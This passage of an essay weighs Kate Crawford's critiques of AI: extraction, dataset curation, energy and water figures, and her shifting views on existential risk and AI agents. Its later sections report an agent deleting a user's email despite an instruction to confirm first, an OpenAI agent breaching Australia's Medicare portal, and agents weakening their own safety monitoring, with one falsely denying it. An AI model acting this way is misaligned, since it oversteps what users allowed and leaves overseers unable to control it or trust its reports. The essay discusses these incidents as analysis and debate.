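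Capable AI, however, creates a problem for her remedy. The warehouse workers and the Hollywood writers had bargaining power because their employers needed them. If AI can do most of the work, a strike threatens the employer much less. The labour chapter leaves out the replacement of workers, which may be the most direct way for AI to shift power from them to owners.

### What reviewers objected to

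In *AI as extraction*, the sociologist David Beer wondered whether anyone can analyse something "as vast as AI" in such wide-ranging terms. Crawford chose the breadth deliberately. She uses "AI" for "the massive industrial formation that includes politics, labor, culture, and capital", and "machine learning" for the techniques. She argues that a narrower definition suits the companies because it leaves the mines and warehouses out of the discussion.

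That is a fair reason to look at mines and warehouses, but, as with the Echo map, including them makes it hard to say what AI is responsible for. The earth chapter includes the pollution from container ships, which carried goods around the world long before machine learning. Crawford also reports an estimate that Tesla alone uses half of the world's lithium. If so, the lithium from the ponds at Silver Peak is mostly for cars. The estimate was almost certainly too high when she repeated it in 2024, because Tesla by then made only about one in ten of the world's electric cars, but other carmakers use much of the rest of the lithium.

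Another objection is that the book deals almost entirely with AI's harms. Jansen and Pooley, who admire it, point out that Crawford does not consider medical uses, such as the software Pasquale describes that helps dermatologists tell malignant moles from benign ones. A list of harms alone cannot show that a technology does more harm than good, or that it serves only the powerful.

At a talk in Melbourne in 2024, an audience member asked Crawford about protein folding and weather prediction. She called the work on proteins "extraordinary" and said that the further an AI system is from social systems, the more comfortable she is with it. Health care worries her because medical studies have long neglected women, so a system trained on them learns less about women's bodies. Distance from social systems is a reasonable rule of thumb for where to be careful, but it doesn't help in deciding what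 to do about a skewed diagnostic tool that still catches cancers doctors miss. Protein research is also valuable largely because it contributes to medicine, the field that worries her.

A reviewer for AI and Faith made the milder complaint that the book's criticisms were "not radically different" from the worries in popular magazines, but thought that telling the criticisms as a single story made them persuasive.

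### Captions written for search engines

After the book, Crawford looked more closely at how the different kinds of extraction reinforce each other. In the 2024 lecture she described a cycle in which companies collect more data to improve their models, the larger datasets take more computation, and this requires more data centres, which need more electricity, water and minerals. The new capacity then makes even larger models possible, which need more data. Each step is plausible, and the first decade of large neural networks largely fits the pattern. But the cycle is not inevitable, because developers can also improve a model through better methods or better-chosen data.

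Her evidence about data came from Knowing Machines, a research project she leads. Buschek and Thorp examined LAION-5B in *Models All The Way Down*. LAION-5B is a set of more than five billion captioned images that a German non-profit released in 2022. The image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney were trained partly on it. Looking at every image for one second each would take a person working full time 781 years.

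The developers used software to choose these images. They searched the web for pictures with "alt text", a written description that website owners attach to an image, mainly for blind users. OpenAI's CLIP model then scored how well each description matched its picture, and the developers kept every pair above a threshold of 0.26 to 0.28, depending on the language. Raising the threshold by 0.01 would have removed about 937 million pairs. The images are not sorted into categories, so researchers cannot read through the categories as Crawford and Paglen did with ImageNet.

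This method works best with carefully written alt text, which online shops have a reason to provide because they want search engines to find their products. Buschek and Thorp conclude that the dataset is "powerfully shaped by commercial logics". In her lecture Crawford went further, saying that shopping sites were the largest source of images, with Shopify first and eBay second. The published investigation does not quite support that. It lists nearly 155 million pairs from Pinterest, 140 million from Shopify and 72 million from SlidePlayer, a site for sharing presentations, and does not mention eBay. Shopify's pairs make up 2.4 per cent of the dataset, so the way shops write captions is better evidence of commercial influence than the number of images they supply.

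*Calculating Empires* (2023), which Crawford made with Joler, is a 24-metre-long mural that traces technology and power over five centuries, from the printing press to deepfakes. It won the Silver Lion at the 2025 Venice Architecture Biennale, according to Crawford's biography at the Knight First Amendment Institute. In Melbourne, she drew the lesson from it that power has concentrated before and that "empires do fall".

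Crawford's essay on AI "slop", the low-quality synthetic text and pictures now all over the internet, is gloomier. *Eating the Future* (Crawford, 2025) compares AI to a body that eats human culture, burns energy and excretes slop, which it then eats again. She cites studies in which models degenerate when they learn from too much of their own output, and predicts that "AI will eat itself, then gradually collapse into nonsense and noise". The studies show a real risk for developers who train on unfiltered data, but developers can filter it, and the essay itself mentions their work on better synthetic data. The models of late 2026 show no sign of collapse.

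### Electricity and water

Crawford argues that AI consumes a great deal of resources and that companies hide how much. In a comment for *Nature* in February 2024, she called the full costs "closely guarded corporate secrets", as reported in The Decoder's *Generative AI's environmental costs are closely guarded corporate secrets, scientist criticizes*. She asked for more efficient models and redesigned data centres, and supported Senator Ed Markey's bill to have a federal agency work on measuring AI's environmental impact. Congress did not pass it that session.

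Some of her own figures reflect the scarcity of good data. In the book she reports that running a single language model produced more than 660,000 pounds of carbon dioxide, as much as five cars over their lifetimes. The 2019 study she cites, by Emma Strubell and colleagues, gave a figure of about 626,000 pounds for an unusual procedure in which a computer tests thousands of model designs. Training BERT, a standard language model of the time, produced about 1,400 pounds.

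Her figures for single queries also look too high. She told the Melbourne audience that a question to ChatGPT takes 15 times as much energy as a web search, and in *Eating the Future* she wrote "at least ten times". A month before that essay appeared, Google reported that the median text question to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, slightly less than the 0.3 it gave for a web search in 2009. Google's figure excludes training, and making video takes far more energy, but the tenfold gap had probably disappeared for ordinary text questions.

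The totals for electricity use are more favourable to her. In April 2025 the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. It expected them to use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, just under 3 per cent, with the specialised servers that mostly run AI accounting for almost half of the increase. Citing this forecast, Crawford says that AI will use as much electricity as Japan by 2030, but the IEA's comparison with Japan covers all data centres, including those that store email and stream films.

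AI therefore accounts for a small but fast-growing share of the world's electricity use. The forecast of 945 terawatt-hours is also far below one that Crawford quoted in 2021, from a Swedish team that expected data-centre demand to grow about fifteenfold by 2030. A fifteenfold rise to 945 terawatt-hours would have to start from 63, and data centres already used about three times that in 2010.

Water use is harder to judge from totals, because shortages are local. MIT's *Explained* points out that cooling can strain a town's supply. Crawford's best example is The Dalles in Oregon, where Google's data centre used 29 per cent of the city's water during a drought. Science News' *Generative AI is an energy hog* notes that power stations need water too. In 2024 the US government's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres had consumed about 66 billion litres on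 site in the previous year, and that generating their electricity had consumed about 800 billion more. The source of the electricity therefore affects the national total more than how companies cool their chips, though cooling may matter more to a dry town with a data centre next door.

Air pollution is local too. In South Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI reached the limit of the electrical grid and installed gas generators, which emit nitrogen dioxide and formaldehyde. Crawford notes that the people living nearby, most of them Black, already had high rates of asthma. A global percentage does not measure the pollution in their air. Unlike the lithium mining at Silver Peak, these generators are there because of AI.

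## What Crawford says about existential risk, 2016 to 2026

Crawford usually argues that warnings of extinction draw attention and money away from harms like those in South Memphis, and that some of the people giving the warnings profit from them. She has seldom argued that advanced AI could not cause human extinction. Her tone grew harsher between 2016 and 2024. In March 2026 she turned to AI agents and the problem of keeping AI under human control.

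### From "valuable" to "a very dangerous ideology"

In June 2016, shortly before the White House symposium on AI's near-term effects, Crawford published *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem* in the New York Times. She named Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had warned of machines becoming smarter than humans. Their warnings had attracted millions of dollars and prompted many conferences, she wrote, but "this hand-wringing is a distraction" from the sexism and racism that developers were already building into software. In a later passage, quoted by Boing Boing, she wrote that the loudest voices were affluent white men. For them, perhaps, the biggest threat was an "artificially intelligent apex predator", while people who already faced bias had more immediate threats. Crawford was explaining why some people might overlook present harms, and did not accuse them of profiting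 from the alarm.

That October she wrote a more measured comment for *Nature* with the law professor Ryan Calo. The summary above the article says that fears about the future are distracting researchers. In the text, however, Crawford and Calo (2016) list three existing responses to AI's social effects: complying with rules, designing products around users' values, and conducting thought experiments, including those about a superintelligence that destroys humanity. They call all three "valuable" but insufficient, even together.

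They proposed adding "social-systems analysis", the study of how an AI system affects everyone it touches, from its conception to its regulation. One example of the need for it is pneumonia software, later cited by AI Now, that advised doctors to send patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so its records rarely showed them going on to need further care. Someone examining only the algorithm could easily miss the hospital rule that caused the error.

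By 2023 Crawford was discussing ChatGPT and its successors. In the *Issues in Science and Technology* podcast interview *To Solve the AI Problem, Rely on Policy, Not Technology*, she called the attention to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as broadly capable as a person, "an enormous distraction". She thought it obscured the technical errors of language models and the harm they could do in hospitals, schools and courts.

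She also argued against the idea that AI is too mysterious to regulate, which she blames on enchanted determinism. She said it is hard to say exactly how a neural network reaches an answer, but "we know how we train them" and what the algorithms are for. She wanted governments to require tests of AI before the public uses it, as they do for aircraft and medicines. She had sometimes been "on the fence" about whether existing agencies would be enough. She now expected the United States to need a specialised one, although AI Now's 2018 report had argued the opposite.

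The term "enchanted determinism" fits an official who buys a scoring system because it seems infallible. It fits people who warn about extinction less well, because although they may agree that nobody fully understands these systems, many conclude that governments should regulate AI more.

Crawford put her case most concisely in the abstract of *Who's Afraid of AI?*, a talk planned for late 2023 at the University of California, Irvine, that did not take place. She wrote that "the loudest alarmists about existential risk are also the architects of the technology", and that by sustaining this paradox they were gaining unprecedented investment and political power. She also wrote that AI was meanwhile doing lasting damage, which she planned to describe as ecological, economic and electoral.

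A year later, in her Melbourne lecture, she named Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and joked that the men predicting an apocalypse were also offering to save everyone from it. According to State Library Victoria's machine-made transcript, she said this was "more than just self-serving" and called it "a very dangerous ideology" that distracts people from real and immediate harms. Eight years earlier, she had said it was valuable to think about the same possibility.

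In the lecture she also said that Google's chatbot Gemini had told a graduate student "please die". She called this "less of a bug and more of a feature" of how companies train models on huge, barely curated collections of text. Her explanation is plausible, but the incident is also a small example of why many people worry about advanced AI, since developers cannot reliably make a model behave as they intend.

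### Who gives the warnings, and what they gain

The claims in the Irvine abstract need different kinds of evidence. One can count who gives the warnings, measure whether attention shifts, and estimate how much damage AI does. One can also measure what the people giving the warnings have gained, but the suggestion that they keep raising the alarm for that gain is a claim about motive. None of these claims, if true, would make extinction less likely.

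The best-known warning, a single sentence published in May 2023, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some critics called it an industry ploy. Brauner and Chan (2023) replied in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that most signatories were academics who did not work for industry. Brauner and Chan had both volunteered to help word the statement and collect signatures, so they knew the list well and had a stake in defending it.

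Crawford wrote "loudest", though, and a few chief executives can attract more attention than a hundred professors, so her claim is partly right. But it leaves out much of the movement. In *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the newsletter Obsolete introduced interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, and named Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member. Hinton and Bengio are among the architects of modern AI, but Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and Bengio is a university professor. More recently, according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026), the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and said both companies were "gambling with our lives". Coxon gave up a job at one of the companies that Crawford says benefit from the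 alarm.

People who work for AI companies also play down the risk, so if working for one discredits warnings, it should discredit their reassurances too. A vice president at Google co-wrote *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine Noema that makes much the same argument as Crawford. Crawford worked for Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, when she gave the Melbourne lecture.

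Investment in AI has been enormous, but investors could also see that hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT. To show that warnings brought in the money, Crawford's abstract would have to compare companies that warn with equally successful ones that do not, and it doesn't. Nvidia also fits her argument poorly, because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has repeatedly criticised talk of doom, yet the company has made more profit from the boom than any AI laboratory.

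The evidence on political power is also mixed. Musk was influential in Washington by the time of Crawford's lecture, but he had just spent more than $250 million supporting Donald Trump and other Republicans. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and is not neutral, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI's opportunities, rather than its risks, were driving many political decisions in 2025 and 2026. But *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that when other researchers backed Coxon's warning in September 2026, the Pentagon rejected it. Alarm more plausibly leads to power through costly safety rules, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. That is a reason to write the rules carefully, whatever the motives of the people asking for them.

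A company can also exaggerate a danger that is real. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) argue in *The men building AI want us to fear it* that the industry's leaders may have self-serving reasons for backing a slowdown, but that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. A developer can build a technology and still sincerely fear it. It may believe that rivals will build the technology anyway and that it is safer to stay ahead of them. This reasoning is convenient for the developer and may be wrong, but it does not show that the fear is fake.

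### Whether the alarm distracts

The claim about distraction is the oldest part of Crawford's position and the easiest to test, at least on the public. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested it in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (*PNAS*, 2025), using three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, then answered questions about how much various risks worried them.

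The participants worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction. Headlines about catastrophe made them worry more about catastrophe, but no less about immediate harms. This is strong evidence against the idea that ordinary readers have a fixed amount of concern to divide among dangers.

The experiments provide little evidence about lawmakers or funders. A reader can worry about two things at once, but foundations have limited money and legislative committees have limited time for hearings. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, while Crawford is complaining about years of coverage. And they did not study AI researchers, whom she and Calo mainly had in mind in 2016. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci has made a similar complaint about researchers more recently. After she gave a speech about problems such as chatbot addiction, an audience member objected that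 these were already known. According to Futurism's *Fear and Loathing*, she replied, "I keep seeing people discuss mass unemployment versus human extinction." This is one person's impression, though she was speaking to the researchers she was complaining about.

The Noema essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* makes the best case that concern about existential risk distracts from present harms, because it focuses on the limits of lawmaking and research. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out that governments pass a limited number of laws each year and that academics cannot study every danger. Some measures against one danger also make it harder to deal with another. Restricting the open release of models and training sets, for example, might help prevent an AI system from spreading beyond human control, but it could make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. Crawford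 and Paglen could study ImageNet, and her colleagues could study LAION-5B, because the makers had released these training sets.

Richards and colleagues object to making extinction from AI a global priority, though they do not want research on it to stop. They compare it to an asteroid strike, which would be terrible but is so improbable that societies sensibly spend little on preventing it. The comparison assumes that extinction from AI is also improbable, which is the main point in dispute. Franzen reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. If that is even roughly right, limited resources are a reason to spend more on preventing extinction.

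Their reason for thinking extinction very unlikely is more interesting than anything in Crawford's statements on the subject, because it concerns the risk itself. AI depends on people for electricity, chips, mines and repairs, so a rational AI system would have reason to keep people alive. It could do without them only after the whole supply chain had become automatic, and Richards and colleagues expect that to take a long time and to give people many chances to intervene. That is reassuring if people notice those moments and are willing to stop. Brauner and Chan see economic pressure pushing the other way, towards replacing workers and giving AI systems more autonomy. (The Noema essay is less help to Crawford on the environment. It calls the carbon emissions of AI "minuscule" beside those of computing as a whole.)

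Governments kept addressing present harms when alarm about extinction was at its height. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered discrimination and workers' rights as well as safety tests for the most powerful models. The EU's AI Act bans some uses of emotion recognition and makes developers assess whether their largest models pose systemic risks. Perhaps lawmakers would have done more about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction, or perhaps they would have paid less attention to AI altogether. When Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, he removed its protections against both present harms and future risks.

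Brauner and Chan argue that existential risk and present harms share causes. They cite an American health system whose software estimated patients' needs from the cost of their past care. Less money had been spent on Black patients, so the software underestimated their needs. Its designers had failed to specify what they wanted, and Brauner and Chan expect the same kind of failure to be far more dangerous in a more capable system. They also blame competition, which leads companies to release products before anyone has checked them. They therefore call for independent audits, public oversight of computing power and data, and more public funding for research outside industry. Crawford has asked for audits since 2017. The overlap has limits, since auditing a model's behaviour will not raise a cobalt miner's pay. But it supports the view of Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), who call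 the conflict between the two groups "apparent".

### Agents in Barcelona, March 2026

Crawford began to write about AI agents shortly after the Melbourne lecture. In *AI Agents Will Be Manipulation Engines*, Crawford (2024) predicted that in 2025 people would commonly talk to a personal agent that knew their schedule, their friends and the places they went. Companies would design the agent to charm people into giving it access to their thoughts and actions, and people would wrongly feel that it was on their side. Few people had used such agents when she wrote this, so she does not object to discussing future dangers as such.

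Crawford returned to the subject of agents in March 2026, in a conversation at the Mobile World Congress with Michael Weening, chief executive of the broadband company Calix (MWC Barcelona programme). Her main example was an accident in February. Summer Yue, a director of safety research at Meta, had connected the agent OpenClaw to her email and told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her messages anyway. Ahmed (2026) recounts in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer "like I was defusing a bomb".

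Yue had first tried the agent on a small test inbox. Her real one was much larger, and agents that run out of working memory compress what came before, which in this case apparently included her instruction to ask first. Crawford said the agent had deleted the "entire inbox", which may be an exaggeration, since Yue did reach her computer. But she was right to ask how anyone can test agents well enough to delegate to them if a safety director at Meta has this trouble.

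In 2016, Crawford and Calo mentioned a "red button" that Google proposed for stopping AI systems that get out of hand. They listed it under companies' attempts to comply with rules and avoid scrutiny, an approach they considered ad hoc. The paper they cited, by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute in Oxford, was about how to build agents that do not learn to avoid interruption. Yue needed only a stop button that worked from her phone. Still, this research, which grew out of concerns about existential risk, addressed a problem that Crawford now regards as urgent.

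After such accidents, Crawford said, the parties involved pass responsibility to one another until nobody holds it, which she called accountability laundering. Companies had done this for a decade, she said, by telling people that "the algorithm did it". Agents make it easier because more parties are involved. Crawford described a "shell game" in which the designer, the company deploying the agent, its business client and the user can each say they do not yet know who is responsible. The user may also take the blame, as Yue did when she called her accident a "rookie mistake", although the agent had ignored a plain instruction.

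Crawford's remedy is accountability forensics, her term for systems that record where each decision was made, so that investigators can trace the whole chain and find out who was responsible. She expected regulators to demand this. Ahmed also reports her view that the standards for agents were still open and that the people in the room could help set them. She wanted agents to be "profoundly useful and helpful", but warned that they gave attackers new ways in and could be "cognitively really quite dangerous".

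Tracing decisions does not address everything Crawford raised. An agent has to read people's messages and calendars to manage them, which she said "upends privacy as we have known it". That would be true even if the agent never made a mistake and someone was responsible for every decision. Crawford also asked what the red lines for agents should be and told the audience to imagine agents on the battlefield. Ahmed adds that reports already described AI-assisted bombing in Iran, with software shortening the time between choosing a target and striking it. Tracing is even less adequate here, because red lines have to apply before a strike, and a record of who approved it may help a court only afterwards.

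Ahmed's two articles don't quote Crawford as saying anything about extinction or calling concern about it a distraction. The occasion may explain this, since she was speaking at a trade fair where many companies hoped to sell agents. She still demands testing, transparency and an identifiable person in charge, as she did in 2017. The main change is the kind of failure she describes. The systems in her early work did harm by applying a bad classification exactly as designed, while Yue's agent did something its user had told it not to do.

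### The incidents of 2026

Much more serious failures of this kind became known later in the year. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June one of its agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

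This was both a present harm and a failure of control. It fits Crawford's analysis well, since a company's agent entered a public system and the government did not have the information for about three months. A legal duty to report incidents might have prevented that delay, but better methods of controlling AI would not have.

Another disclosure raises a further problem for Crawford's remedy, accountability forensics. On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, as ABC News reports in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said the cause might be a "benign" excess of persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. Accountability forensics depends on reliable records, which an agent can damage by weakening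 monitoring and misreporting what it did. Crawford's proposal therefore needs the research on control and honesty that people worried about existential risk have long asked for. The disclosure also weakens her answer to enchanted determinism, because knowing how it trained its agents was not enough for OpenAI to explain what they did.

None of these incidents came close to threatening humanity, and they do not show that extinction is likely. But some involve behaviour, such as evading oversight, that is a necessary step in theories of how AI could cause extinction. Crawford's distinction between a hypothetical future danger and a real present one no longer holds for AI agents, because the same failure can be an example of both. It still holds for much of the rest of her subject, such as emotion recognition in job interviews and gas generators in Memphis, which do harm while entirely under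 human control.

### The argument since September

A brief search found no public statement by Crawford about existential risk after March 2026, so it is unclear whether these events have changed her mind. Others have taken up her old argument. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) wrote that talk of apocalypse leads people to ignore data centres and AI in war while executives grow rich. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball called extinction a story imposed by the industry. The left is divided, however. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in the left-wing magazine The Nation, Futrelle (2026) responded to the reports of AI's destructive power by urging readers to be afraid and governments to regulate aggressively.

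The AI Now Institute remains sceptical of extinction warnings, though its arguments vary. In an undated statement from the institute, Amba Kak says that talk of existential risk distracts from the fact that "the thing that really scares these companies is regulation". Her argument, like Crawford's Irvine abstract, is about what companies want. Her colleague Boyan Milanov treats rogue agents as a real problem and blames companies for it. According to the institute's press page, he told the New York Times in October 2026 that companies were responsible for failing to follow standard cybersecurity protocols.

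In WIRED that November, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, separated real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and pointed to the standards and methods of the established field of risk assessment. Her argument is about whether the danger is real, not about motives, and it is reasonable to ask anyone who offers a figure like Hubinger's 10 per cent how they arrived at it. But the methods work best where engineers understand a system and have records of how it fails. Those records do not exist for AI more capable than any yet built, and their absence does not mean the risk is small.
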